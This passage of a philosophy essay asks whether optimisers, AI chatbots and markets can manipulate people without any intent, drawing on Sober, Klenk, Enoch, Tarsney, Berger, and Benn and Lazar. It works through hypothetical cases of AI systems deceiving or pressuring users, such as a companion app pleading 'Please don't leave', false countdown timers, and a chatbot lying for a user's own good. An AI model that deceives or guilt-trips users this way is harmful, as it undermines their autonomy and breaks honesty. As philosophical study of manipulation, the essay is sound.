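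Other shops could fall between these two, because a tendency can explain more or less of a feature's presence. Suppose people's true rates of clicking are 2% for the plain message and 2.6% for the countdown. A program that shows each message 10,000 times and keeps the one that gets more clicks will choose the countdown more than 99 times in 100. If it shows each message only 100 times, and tosses a coin when they tie, it will choose the countdown about 61 times in 100. A coin alone would choose it 50 times in 100. So in the short test, the countdown's effect on people explains some of the program's choice, and luck explains most of it. The word "partly" in the selection condition sets no minimum, so some programs will manipulate people only slightly more than a coin toss would. That seems tolerable, because people already apply the concept of manipulation in degrees.

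### Selecting for clicks

The first shop's program counts clicks and has no measure of false belief. It would have kept any text that got 261 clicks, whether or not the text misled anyone. So one might say that the program selects for clicks, and that misleading people is only a by-product. In that case, the countdown is there because it tends to get clicks, and its tendency to mislead doesn't help explain why it is there.

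The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* a trait helps here. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), he says there is selection of a trait when individuals with it are fitter on average than individuals without it. Selection for a trait requires that having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. For example, hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises. Animals whose hearts thump do better than animals without hearts, so there was selection of thumping, but there was selection only for pumping because the thumping didn't cause them to do better.

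Sober illustrated the difference with a toy. As *From Toys to Games* describes it, the toy holds balls of different sizes and colours, and four platforms with holes that are widest in the top platform and narrowest in the bottom one. Only the smallest balls can fall all the way through. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size.

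This distinction makes the objection about clicks seem confused. A clock or a colour is a trait of a message, whereas clicks determine which kind of message there will be more of, as offspring do for animals. Evolution selected for pumping blood because pumping led to offspring, so it is no coincidence that hearts pump blood. Similarly, we need to know which of the countdown's traits led to the clicks.

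We can find out by changing one trait at a time. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, gives the example of someone who wonders whether the whisky or the ice is making her tipsy. She can try whisky without ice, and then iced water. Geneticists do much the same when they disable one of two genes that always occur together, then the other, then both. The shop could test a third message, with digits that move like a clock but only show the number of kettles sold. If it gets 258 clicks, then the movement was catching people's eyes and the false belief made hardly any difference. The belief was like a useless gene that spreads because it sits next to a useful one, which biologists call hitchhiking. If the third message gets 203 clicks, the belief in a deadline caused the extra clicks, and the program selected for it.

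In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together, natural selection cannot select for one and not the other. A breeder could care about a heart's pumping and not its thumping, but natural selection has no mind, and they thought there were no laws of selection that could make the distinction instead. If they were right, there would be no fact about whether the shop's program, which is also mindless, selected for the false belief or for the moving digits.

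But the two of them also accepted that there is a fact about whether whisky or ice makes people tipsy, and Sober points out that selection for a trait is the same sort of fact. Selection for pumping just means that pumping caused animals to leave more offspring. A scientist needs a mind to run the experiment, but what she discovers would have been true without her. Fodor came close to conceding this when he accepted that a version of the toy with round red marbles sorts for shape and not for colour because of how the mechanism works. On the shop's website, the customers are a large part of the mechanism. If a false sense of urgency is what moves them, the program selects for that, although nothing in the program represents urgency or falsehood.

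A stronger form of the objection is that the customers responded to the belief that time was short, and a true countdown would have worked just as well. If the kettle's deadline were real and nothing else changed, the clicks should stay at 260. So perhaps the program selected for urgency, and kept the falsehood only because it accompanied the urgency.

The best reply is to compare rules for showing the clock. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the kettle has a real deadline on one day in ten. An honest rule shows the clock only on those days. It gets 260 clicks per 10,000 showings then and 200 the rest of the time, an average of 206. A dishonest rule shows the clock every day and averages 260. A program that tests both will keep the dishonest rule, and that rule's entire advantage comes from the days when the clock is false. The program therefore selects for misleading people, whatever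 its designers set it to count. The original shop had no honest rule to test because its offer never ends, so hurrying people there always meant misleading them. A companion app is in much the same position. An honest rule would let it plead only when someone would really miss the user, so it would hardly ever plead.

Sometimes the objectionable effect is only a by-product of what an optimiser selects for. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people kept writing partly out of anger, and not out of guilt. An optimiser working on them would therefore not have selected for guilt, even if the plea made a few of them feel guilty. It might have selected for annoying them, which is about as bad.

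The word "explained" raises a separate worry, because Sober has argued that natural selection can never explain why an individual organism has the traits it has. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, argues that a prominent critic of this position fails to engage with it, while *The negative view of natural selection* argues that the position itself is wrong because it relies on a flawed test of what counts as an explanation. The selection condition doesn't depend on who is right. The programming slip explains why the message has a clock in it. The clicks only explain why customers see this message instead of the plain one, and nobody in the dispute denies that selection can explain which kinds survive.

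### Fireflies and false alarms

Biologists write about deception in creatures that have no intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, want a theory that covers both these fireflies and human liars. The theory also has to distinguish deception from mere error, since people often acquire false beliefs without being deceived. Most theories of human deception make this distinction by requiring an intention, which excludes the fireflies. Pepp and colleagues had the same difficulty with Daniel's stranger and the algorithm.

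Artiga and Paternotte solve this problem by appealing to functions. A thing's function, in their sense, is the effect that explains why it exists. A screwdriver gets its function from a designer's intention, and a heart gets its function from natural selection. A state is deceptive if and only if it has the function of misinforming someone, or of keeping information from her, and it succeeds. Low-ranking capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant monkeys and leaves more food for the caller. A capuchin may also give the call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator. The monkeys who hear the call acquire the same false belief in both cases. But alarm calls exist because they have been accurate often enough, so a sincere false alarm is an error, like Jane's, and does not have the function of misinforming anyone.

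Intentions still have a place in this theory, as one source of functions. When Bill Clinton denied having had sexual relations with "that woman", his denial had the function of producing a false belief because he meant it to. The theory also applies to cases where nobody knows how much the deceiver intended. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with his rival Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) extends this to people, arguing that their behaviour can be deceptive without any intention to deceive if its function is to mislead.

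Many biologists prefer to say that deception must benefit the deceiver, and usually that it must also harm the target. Artiga and Paternotte disagree, because people tell white lies, and some tell lies that help others at a small cost to themselves. They admit that they found no real example of this in other animals and had to invent some. If manipulation works in the same way, then a line can manipulate Ruth whether or not the company makes money from it, and a fitness app can manipulate its users into better health.

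All this makes it hard to maintain that only an intention could separate manipulation from accident. It gives less support to the claim that a mindless process can be manipulative in the sense that implies criticism, since a biologist who calls a firefly deceptive is not criticising it. The theory of deception also does not provide a theory of manipulation. Krstić, in *We should move on from signalling-based analyses of biological deception*, calls the functional account the best current theory of deception, partly because a rival account would have to rely on manipulation, which still has no satisfactory definition.

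Klenk has moved in the same direction on one point of his indifference view, on which the manipulator doesn't choose a method for its power to reveal reasons. He earlier required that the manipulator *aim* for someone to do, think or feel something. In the later version from Cardiff University, an influence need only be non-accidental, and its function can make it non-accidental even if no one intended it. His example is the "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and very hard to cancel. The design's function is to lock customers in, and this explains why it is there, whatever any particular designer was thinking. Klenk adds that even when someone did intend the effect, that intention is often only weakly connected to what happens to an individual user. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, has said that its makers knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology,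 but Parker was not choosing what any one user would see.

### Babies, films and early customers

The selection condition still counts too much as manipulation. A baby's cry is presumably there because it brings adults running, and they run before they have thought about it. Film studios show unfinished films to test audiences and keep the scenes that make them weep. If manipulation is any influence that bypasses deliberation and is there because it does, babies and film studios manipulate people all the time. Barnhill's ideals give a better result, because the baby usually needs something, so the parents' alarm suits the situation, just as sadness suits a sad film. But then the selection condition only rules out accidental influences, and we still need an account of which non-accidental ones are objectionable. The old disputes about whether manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people or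 puts pressure on them therefore matter as much to the process view as to its rivals.

Another problem is that the condition depends on history. The first shop's program showed the false countdown 10,000 times before settling on it. During that trial, customers saw the clock because of a programming slip and a random choice, as they did in the second shop. By this condition, then, the program was not yet manipulating anyone. If customer 9,000 saw the clock during the trial and customer 30,000 saw it afterwards, the program manipulated only the later customer, although both saw the same clock, formed the same false belief and bought the same kettle. Ruth's case raises the same problem, because her app may still have been testing the line when she saw it.

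Artiga and Paternotte accept a similar result for deception. They imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse an existing signal. They count this as a collective error, because the signal's misleading effect did not contribute to the spread of the misuse. Deception begins only when the misuse persists because it misleads. This need not take long, since they allow functions to be based on recent history. A program that tests thousands of messages a day could reach that point within hours.

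It seems better to accept that the early customers were victims of an error than to extend the history backwards. The language model behind Ruth's app learnt to write from people, who say "Please don't leave" partly because it works, so perhaps the line already had its function before the first test. But then a parrot that has picked up "Don't leave me" from a lonely owner might be manipulating every visitor to the house, and few people will want to say that.

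One complaint against the agent-centred view was that it treats two identical messages differently because of a fact about someone else's mind, which the reader cannot see. Some people will object to the process view on similar grounds, since it treats two identical countdowns differently because of a program's past, which the customers cannot see either.

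## The view that starts from the person who has been manipulated

The two customers who saw the false countdown would make the same complaint, and neither is likely to care what the program had learnt by then. Target-centred accounts start from what happened to the customers, which is what their complaint is about.

Klenk's indifference view is about whoever or whatever does the influencing. But in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) argues that "manipulative" and "manipulated" need separate accounts. A man who tries every trick on a colleague behaves manipulatively, but she has not been manipulated if she notices none of the tricks and does what she was going to do anyway. Klenk thinks the reverse can also happen, so people can be manipulated without a manipulator.

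Manipulated behaviour looks the same from the outside as behaviour that isn't manipulated. Someone who buys a television because of a con does the same thing as someone who buys it on honest advice. Klenk proposes that the difference is an injustice, meaning the violation of a right or entitlement. On his account, behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way, and the injustice is what makes it manipulated. He uses "behaviour" to cover beliefs, desires and emotions as well as actions, so the account applies to both Ruth's guilt and her lost forty minutes.

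### Othello and the machine

Iago cared only whether what he told Othello would convince him that his wife, Desdemona, was unfaithful, not whether it gave him a good reason to believe so. Klenk counts this neglect as a violation of Othello's rights, and it explains why Othello came to believe she was unfaithful.

If Desdemona had really been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago got him to hold it. Klenk concludes that whether a belief is manipulated depends on its history, not its content.

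Klenk then imagines that Iago turns out to be a cyborg, like the android Ava in the film *Ex Machina* (2014). Ava feigns love for a programmer so that he will help her escape, then leaves him to die. Whatever is wrong with Othello's belief seems just as wrong if a machine produced it. So, according to Klenk, what matters is how Iago influenced Othello, not who or what Iago is.

This example is less neutral than it looks, because most people will see a machine with Iago's cunning as having a mind. A better test would replace Iago with an optimiser that tried out rumours and handkerchiefs on thousands of husbands and kept whatever made them jealous. Othello's belief would be as false and as dangerous as before. But someone who holds the agent-centred view can accept this and still deny that the belief was *manipulated*. The example shows only that Othello is no better off when a machine deceives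 him, which is a weaker conclusion than Klenk needs.

Klenk defends each half of the "if and only if". He argues that an injustice is necessary by imagining Othello's suspicion without one. If Othello had come to suspect Desdemona because of a bad dream, or because he was going mad, his belief would have been tragic but not manipulated. Klenk says that if sulking to get a partner's attention, or flirting, produces manipulated behaviour, it involves some small injustice, though the result may still be welcome. In his chess example, Iago makes a series of moves that suggest an attack on one side of the board, Othello defends that side, and Iago attacks on the other. Klenk says that Iago has fooled Othello without manipulating him, because the rules of chess don't require players to care about each other's reasons.

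The reply about flirting is hard to accept as it stands, because it isn't obvious which right a flirt violates, unless it is the right not to be manipulated. Klenk himself says that the injustice in such cases consists in manipulative behaviour. He isn't arguing in a circle, since he has a separate account of manipulative behaviour, but we then have to recognise the manipulation before we can find the injustice.

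Klenk also argues from disagreement. In an unpublished experiment, he and two colleagues showed people short descriptions of textbook cases, including Othello's. The participants agreed that the cases were manipulation but disagreed about whether the target had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. If only one of these were the mark of manipulation, many people would be wrong about it, which Klenk finds unlikely in a species that evolved to detect cheats. He suggests that they were all responding to injustice. But people can be good at recognising something without being able to say how, just as most native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical though few can state the rule it breaks.

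### What Klenk takes from Enoch

Klenk's idea comes from a debate about adaptive preferences, which people form because of what they can and can't have. In the fable, a fox decides that he doesn't want the grapes he can't reach. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, is more concerned with a woman whose society expects wives to go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this arrangement and approves of her preference, and no part of her wants to rebel.

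Many philosophers think that a preference is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. On this view, the woman's preference is fully her own, and this is clearer the more completely her society has shaped her. Enoch thinks that such shaping counts against the preference being her own. He doesn't think the fault lies in what she prefers, since another woman, in a place with no such customs, might make the same sacrifice out of love, and her choice could be entirely her own.

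That leaves the history of the preference. All preferences have outside causes, so Enoch needs to say which causes undermine autonomy. He says a preference is less than autonomous if an injustice towards the person who has it shaped it in the appropriate way. In Aesop's fable, the grapes merely hung too high, so no injustice shaped the fox's preference. The case would be different if the grapes had belonged to the fox and someone had taken them from him.

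Klenk takes from this the idea that we can't say what is wrong with an attitude's history in morally neutral terms. He extends it from preferences to beliefs and emotions, and suggests that Enoch has really analysed manipulation. Enoch, however, writes that it isn't clear in what sense deeply oppressed people are "necessarily coerced or manipulated". (Whether customs that nobody designed can manipulate anyone is a question for the structural view.) Enoch also thinks injustice is only one of several things that can make a preference less than autonomous, so he can explain other cases differently, whereas Klenk needs injustice to cover every case of manipulation.

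### The piano in the cellar

If an injustice is enough for manipulation, a great many attitudes might count as manipulated. Klenk discusses two examples of attitudes that plainly aren't. In one, a man who deserves thanks doesn't get any, and he notices how much he wants to be thanked. In the other, which comes from Enoch, a kidnapper locks a woman in a room for years with little in it but a piano. She comes to love playing, and still loves it after her release.

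An injustice helped cause both desires, but Klenk says it doesn't explain them in the right way. The man presumably wanted thanks all along. The captive would have come to love the piano "in similar circumstances minus the injustice", but in real cases of manipulation the injustice is essential.

But it isn't clear what counts as similar circumstances. If nobody had kidnapped the woman, she might never have touched a piano. To get Klenk's result, we have to imagine that she spent those years shut up with a piano for some innocent reason, such as a very long quarantine. We can also imagine an innocent version of Othello's case, in which he hears the same stories and sees the same handkerchief because Iago is an honest man whom somebody else has fooled. Othello would still believe exactly what he believes in the play. So by the test used for the captive, the injustice didn't explain Othello's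 belief in the right way either.

Enoch explains the piano case differently. For him, the shaping of a preference must be sensitive to the injustice of the circumstances, and the injustice of the kidnapping is "entirely tangential" to the piano playing. He admits that this doesn't make everything clear, and relies partly on our ability to recognise an odd causal chain. His explanation doesn't help much with Othello, whose belief was sensitive to how convincing Iago's lies were, not to how unjust they were.

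The people most sensitive to an injustice are those who have noticed it. Suppose a nurse finds out that her hospital pays her less than it pays men for the same work. She believes that the hospital is cheating her, gets angry and joins a union. She does all this only because of the injustice, and she is responding to the fact that it is unjust. She passes Klenk's and Enoch's tests for manipulation, but she is probably less manipulated than anyone else at the hospital.

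In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) raises a similar objection to Enoch. His example is a gay man in a violently homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. The man can't solve this problem alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over the years he comes to value working with them so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression gave him this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the choices the man bases on it nonautonomous, and it would be even stranger to call them manipulated.

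Klenk's account also has trouble with robbery, the textbook case of coercion. The victim hands over his wallet because of an injustice and would not have done so without it. Klenk agrees that coercion and manipulation are different, but his definition does not separate them.

So Klenk can deny that every belief formed under injustice is manipulated, but only by relying on the phrase "in the right way", and neither explanation of that phrase picks out the right cases. Enoch has an easier time because he says autonomy comes in degrees. The worse the injustice, and the larger its part in shaping a preference, the less autonomous the preference is. If it follows that many of our preferences are less than fully autonomous, he thinks that is sad but not implausible. He also allows people to make a preference their own later, perhaps by endorsing it once they understand where it came from. Klenk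 could adopt both ideas, and then a belief formed under a mild injustice would be only mildly manipulated. But the nurse's anger isn't manipulated at all, even though the injustice against her may be serious.

A more promising repair is to restrict the kind of right. Perhaps the injustice must violate a right about how others may influence a person's thinking, such as a right not to be misled. Iago violated such a right. The kidnapper and the hospital violated different rights, or at least a violation of this kind doesn't explain the love of the piano or the nurse's anger. This version handles most of the cases above, though it still needs a way to exclude the robber. But to apply it, we have to know which ways of influencing someone's thinking are wrongful, and that is the old dispute about bypassed reason, trickery and pressure.

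### An injustice with no one behind it

Klenk needs injustices that don't depend on anyone's state of mind, because he wants to show that technology can manipulate people even if it has no mind. He takes one from Miranda Fricker, who calls it hermeneutical injustice. In the early 1970s, many women had no shared term for sexual harassment, so they found it hard to make sense of their experiences or to tell others about them. No particular person was keeping the words from them. People may have helped cause the gap, but Klenk thinks we can explain its effects today without mentioning those people.

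He then argues that technology can contribute to injustice through its "affordances", meaning what it makes easier or harder for the people who use it. A gun in the house makes an argument more likely to end in death, even though the gun has no intentions. A recommender system can make false beliefs more likely. If people are entitled to the truth, as Klenk supposes for the sake of argument, the system contributes to violating that entitlement, and the people who end up with false beliefs have been manipulated. He says the same about low underpasses that keep some citizens away from a public beach.

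The underpasses are an awkward example. Langdon Winner, from whom Klenk takes them, describes them as intentionally low, so someone was responsible for that injustice. People who can't reach the beach also seem to have been kept out, as if by a locked gate, so it is odd to say that the road manipulated them.

Suppose that a landslide blocks the road instead. The citizens are still entitled to use the beach and still can't get there, but this isn't an injustice unless somebody ought to have cleared the road. So an injustice requires more than people failing to get what they are entitled to. We could add that somebody must have failed them, but that brings a person at fault back into the account, this time as a builder or a negligent council, and in the optimiser's version of Ruth's case everyone took proper care. Klenk can answer that some injustices have no culprit, but his account of manipulation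 doesn't settle whether there can be a wrong without a wrongdoer.

What Ruth was entitled to also matters. If she was entitled never to receive a false message, then the plea violated her right, since nothing in the program needed her. But an honest, mistaken Iago would violate Othello's right in the same way, and a misprinted timetable would manipulate everyone who missed a train because of it, which is the same problem as Jane and the mud. If she was instead entitled to a certain amount of care from whoever addressed her, then the schemer violated her right and the misprint violates no one's, but the optimiser can neither take care nor fail to take it. Klenk notices something similar in a footnote. He once argued that technology is manipulative because it cannot care about our reasons, but he is no longer sure whether this makes it manipulative or puts it outside the category.

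An intermediate option is a right not to receive messages that are there because they mislead. The optimiser violates this right, unlike the misprint. But this restates the selection condition as a right, and it brings back the problem of the two customers.

Another worry is circularity. Pettigrew imagines a society that gives women roles in which they care for others and men roles in which they pursue their own interests. Each group comes to want what its roles provide, within reason, and gets it. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether the women's preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but on Enoch's account that depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew thinks there might be no fact about whether it is, not just that the fact would be hard to discover.

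A companion app could create the same puzzle if, over a year, it gets a user to want long conversations at night and then provides them. It is hard to see how anyone has wronged her if the wish is her own, but on Klenk's account the wish may be manipulated if someone has wronged her. To break the circle, Klenk needs a separate reason to say that someone wronged her, such as a lie the app told her in the first month. Enoch recognised this danger and insists that the injustice can't simply be the attack on the person's autonomy that it is supposed to explain.

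### What Ruth would think if she knew more

Klenk looks at where a person's attitudes came from, whereas Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, looks at the effects a message tends to have. On his account, a statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the recipient further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". It is deceptive with respect to a question if it does the same to her beliefs about it.

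Someone is in semi-ideal conditions if she has all the relevant publicly available information and enough time to think about it. The conditions are only "semi" ideal because she may still reason badly or draw the wrong conclusions. Tarsney wants conditions that researchers could actually create, or come close to creating, so that they could find out what people think in them. If he had asked what a perfectly rational person would choose, somebody would have to decide what is rational, and a developer or regulator could use that power to impose its own values.

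Tarsney's test depends on what a person would endorse if she were better informed, which can differ from what she would do with that information. Suppose someone finds a mushroom that is safe to eat, but she doesn't know that it is. She ought to look it up. If she had all the information, she would just eat it, but she would still agree that someone who doesn't know should look it up.

The first example is about beliefs and uses invented numbers. Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that the app will make her less lonely, but under semi-ideal conditions she would say 60%. An advertisement that lowers her estimate to 20% is deceptive. One that raises it to 95% is also deceptive, because her estimate is then off by 35 points instead of 30. One that raises it to 80% is not deceptive because, although it leaves her too confident, it brings her closer to her informed view.

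We usually can't measure the distance between choices, so Tarsney asks only whether the statement tends to move someone from the option she would otherwise have taken to one she would, on informed reflection, think worse. Ruth was going to bed, and with all the facts and time to think, she would presumably say that bed was the better option. So the plea was manipulative, whether it came from the schemer, the child or the optimiser. The plea was made openly, but Tarsney thinks that manipulation need not be covert.

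The adviser's version has an odd consequence if the mistaken research behind it is public. Under semi-ideal conditions, Ruth would read that research too, and she might decide that she ought to stay. In that case the plea doesn't manipulate her, even though it only does her harm. The adviser's good intentions don't explain this, because the schemer could send the same line while the research is public and it wouldn't be manipulative either.

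Tarsney is proposing a standard for text written by AI, not describing what the word ordinarily means. He wants the standard to be stricter than the one people apply to each other, because AI systems can write to millions of people at once and tailor each message. Under his standard, a chatbot that gives someone the wrong train time is being deceptive, and manipulative too if she misses her train. That isn't an objection to his proposal, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use his standard to define what it is to have been manipulated.

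Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions like Tarsney's group simple, fairly harmless cases of deception together with strategic ones. For Berger, a strategic deceiver must have states that work like a belief that the claim is false, a desire that the target believe it, and a belief that its behaviour will bring this about. These states can be minimal, and Berger thinks that even a thermostat has states of this general kind. The schemer qualifies if he knows that nothing needs Ruth and wants her to think otherwise. An optimiser that only measures how long people stay has no desire about what she believes.

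Berger's distinction helps predict what a system will do next, since a system that wants people to hold a false belief may find another way to produce it if the first is blocked. Tarsney allows for this when he says that a system that intends to deceive might mislead people in a wider range of situations. But the system's intention is a fact about the deceiver, and Ruth would not learn from it whether she had been manipulated.

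### When outcome and history come apart

Ruth's evening had a bad outcome and, most people would say, a bad history, so we can't use it to determine which of the two matters. We need cases with only one of them.

Tarsney argues against defining manipulation by what is actually good for people, because an AI system could then lie to people for their own good without counting as manipulative. His examples are a system that exaggerates the short-term health benefits of exercise and one that conceals evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people will believe, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. He therefore appeals to what people would endorse themselves.

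But his own definition allows much of the same thing. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a man that running will cure his insomnia within a week. He takes up running, and he would agree that he should if he had all the facts and time to think. The claim was deceptive about insomnia but not manipulative about running, because it moved him towards a choice he would endorse. It would have been manipulative only if, even on reflection, he would rather not run. Tarsney seems willing to accept this. He objects to defining manipulation as bypassing deliberation because someone might skip deliberation and still be led to a wise choice.

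The people who receive the fitness app's message "I waited for you all day" go running and are glad they did, so on Tarsney's account the message doesn't manipulate them into running. On Klenk's account it does, if they were entitled not to be misled. Klenk's verdict seems closer to what the runners would say. They could be pleased with their new habit and still feel manipulated by the app, just as Othello could complain about Iago even if Desdemona had been unfaithful.

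Tarsney could reply that the runners are complaining about deception, which he has already covered, but that reply doesn't work for the martini lover, whose friends secretly put articles about calories in her way. Suppose every article was true and fair. She has no false belief about calories, and she agrees that she was better off not drinking. If she still has a complaint, as many people would think she does, it must be about how her friends influenced her.

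The reverse can also happen. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether a vaccine has any serious side effects. It answers, truthfully and clearly, that about one person in a million has a dangerous reaction. Many patients who read the answer are frightened by this tiny risk and refuse a vaccine they would have wanted on informed reflection. The answer is manipulative by Tarsney's standard but not by Klenk's, because the patients got exactly the information they were entitled to. A patient who later regretted her decision could hardly say that the chatbot had manipulated her, but the people who run it would still have a good reason to rewrite the answer.

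## The view that social structures can manipulate

Allen Wood thinks there can be "manipulation without a manipulator" in the market and the institution of advertising. These are much larger in scale than a frightening answer about a vaccine, which is a single message that someone could rewrite.

Wood treats coercion in the same way. According to *Manipulation*, Harrison's (2015) review of the book that contains Wood's chapter, Wood looks at what happens to the victim's freedom. Coercion occurs when someone doesn't choose what she does, or chooses it only because she has no acceptable alternative. Harrison gives the example of a tree that pins someone to the ground. It restricts his movement just as much if the wind blew it over as if somebody pushed it, so coercion doesn't require a coercer. Manipulation is subtler, because it leaves people their alternatives and makes some of them less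 attractive, but it can also happen without anybody doing it.

Changing how attractive people's options are is far too broad a criterion for manipulation by itself. Rain makes walking to work less attractive than taking the bus, but it doesn't manipulate commuters. It fails the rest of Wood's definition because it doesn't subvert anyone's reasoning. So a market has to do more than change what things cost to manipulate anyone.

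### Advertisers and advertising

Marcia Baron replies that advertisers manipulate people, but the institution of advertising does not. Harrison reports that she makes a similar point about coercion. If nobody does the coercing, the natural word is "force". For example, a barking dog can force someone to cross the road. Harrison adds that a person who makes someone cross by threatening them may also wrong them and take away some of their dignity, which a dog can't do.

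The point about dignity is less secure than it looks, because a man in a wheelchair may find it humiliating that strangers have to carry him up the steps of a polling station, even if the architect never thought about him. But Baron's main point is appealing, because advertising consists largely of people trying to sell things. If they all stopped, no institution would be left to manipulate anyone. Even the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", seems to have felt the need for a culprit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him comparing the consumer to a man whom demons assail with a passion for silk shirts, then for kitchenware, then for orange squash.

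Some effects of advertising can't be attributed to any single advertiser. Suppose Nina is trying to save money and sees two hundred advertisements a day. She ignores the first 199 without much trouble, but by evening she is tired of saying no and orders a pair of shoes she had decided not to buy. The shoe company showed her one ordinary advertisement, and the other companies wanted her to spend the money on their products instead.

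Harrison finds some support for Wood in the philosopher Michael Cholbi's discussion of "ambient manipulation". Cholbi appeals to ego depletion, the idea that resisting one temptation weakens a person's ability to resist the next. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing the laboratory results, but Nina's case requires only that she get tired. Baron could say that each advertiser manipulated Nina a little, but no single advertiser wore her down, and probably none could have.

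### A market with nobody behind it

Markets are harder for Baron, because there may be no group whose aims match the result. Suppose a hundred firms sell companion apps, and ten of the apps plead with users who say goodbye. The founders of those ten thought the plea was charming, like saying "Oh, don't go!" to a guest at the door. Nobody tests its effect on users. But people spend longer on the apps that plead, and investors, who see only the total minutes, are more willing to keep funding them. Each year, 80% of the pleading apps survive and 50% of the others do. New founders replace the failed apps by copying a surviving app in full, because it seems to be doing well.

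The ratio of pleading apps to the rest starts at 10 to 90 and then grows by a factor of 1.6 (80 divided by 50) every year. On average, 54 of the hundred apps plead after five years, and 92 after ten. By then Ruth would have trouble finding an app that let her go to bed without pleading, because pleading keeps people from leaving. Nobody intended this, since the first founders were being friendly and the later ones were copying a successful product. The investors weren't trying to influence Ruth, and we can suppose that they would have objected to the plea if they had known about it, which counts against suspecting them of what Baron calls recklessness.

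Someone who examined a single app would find a slightly gushing message and a founder who liked it. The connection with guilt shows up only when one compares many apps over several years. A process theorist can accept all this, because competition has done slowly what the shop's program did with the false countdown, and the plea meets the selection condition in both cases. The structural view adds that one may have to look at a whole market to see it.

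Whether social structures can manipulate also affects which remedies would help. *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism* describes a criticism of capitalism on which the problem is a bad hierarchy between particular agents, and points out that more competition and a real chance to leave would go a long way towards fixing that. In the companion-app market, however, competition spread the plea.

The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that we should expect this, because if there is money to be made from a human weakness, somebody in a competitive market will end up making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Sarah Skwire, who suspects that Akerlof and Shiller call certain sales practices manipulative because they find the customers' choices irrational. This is a serious worry for anyone who criticises structures. A critic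 of a market can't point to a plan, as a critic of the schemer can, so it is tempting for her to pick out choices she dislikes and infer that something must have manipulated people into making them. For companion apps, the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues provides better evidence, which people can accept without thinking that talking to a chatbot is foolish.

### Interactional and structural criticism

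Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, discuss systems that use AI to analyse data about people and then target them with something intended to change their behaviour. Examples include advertisements, search results and news feeds. Benn and Lazar distinguish two ways of criticising this practice.

An interactional criticism concerns how dealings between agents directly harm individuals. It relies on claims that people have in their own right, which are enough by themselves to give others duties. A structural criticism concerns the institutions and incentives that grow out of all those dealings, and who ends up with the power, knowledge and money. It includes effects that are tiny for each person but large in total.

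A company can train a program on data from perhaps a fifth of the population, then use it to guess private facts about everyone else from the little they can't avoid sharing, such as which browser they use. Each person's agreement to hand over data may look harmless, but once one person in five has agreed, the other four gain almost nothing by refusing.

Benn and Lazar think the two kinds of criticism also require different things of the critic. Opponents of slavery needed allies to win, but their cause would have been just without any. Nobody has a personal right to a particular distribution of power over the internet, so people have to decide together which one they want, and persuading others is part of what makes a structural cause a good one. In this respect, a structural cause is closer to a campaign for national self-determination than to the campaign against slavery.

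According to Benn and Lazar, undermining someone's decision-making in order to change what she does is manipulation. The influence can be secret, as when a casino has no clocks, or open. They consider the interactional complaint about targeted advertising fairly weak. A given advertisement probably won't move a given person, and advertising is less likely to sway her the more a choice matters to her. Buying the wrong toothpaste does her little harm. Benn and Lazar take the complaint more seriously when recommendations have changed a person's whole view of the world, but they think the main problem with ordinary targeting appears only when we consider large groups of people.

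### Half a per cent of a million people

They call this problem "stochastic manipulation" ("stochastic" means random). The influence is unlikely to change any one person's behaviour, but it noticeably affects the behaviour of a group.

Suppose a political campaign sends a message that preys on the fears of a million people who are about to vote for the other side, and each of them has a 0.5% chance of staying at home because of it. The expected number who stay at home is 1,000,000 × 0.005, or 5,000. If the voters are independent of one another, the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 70, and the chance that fewer than 4,500 stay at home is less than one in a trillion. If the other side was going to win by 3,000 votes, it will now lose, even though the message had only a 0.5% chance of keeping any given voter at home.

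Suppose the other side also has 300,000 supporters who were never going to vote. On election day, 305,000 of its supporters stay at home. If a journalist later asks them whether the message kept them there, they may all say no, and 300,000 will be right. Nobody, including the campaign, can tell which 5,000 are wrong.

The campaign can be this confident only if it knows how well the message works. Suppose it thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.8%. It still estimates that each voter has a 0.5% chance of staying at home, but the total will be about 2,000 or about 8,000, and only the larger number changes the result. A company that has tested many messages on many people will know the rate much better than the public does. Benn and Lazar object that technology companies know how effective their influence is while everyone else has to guess. They add that guessing is itself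 harmful, because people tend to think that advertising works on others and not on themselves, and it is hard to argue in good faith with fellow citizens who you suspect are under someone else's control.

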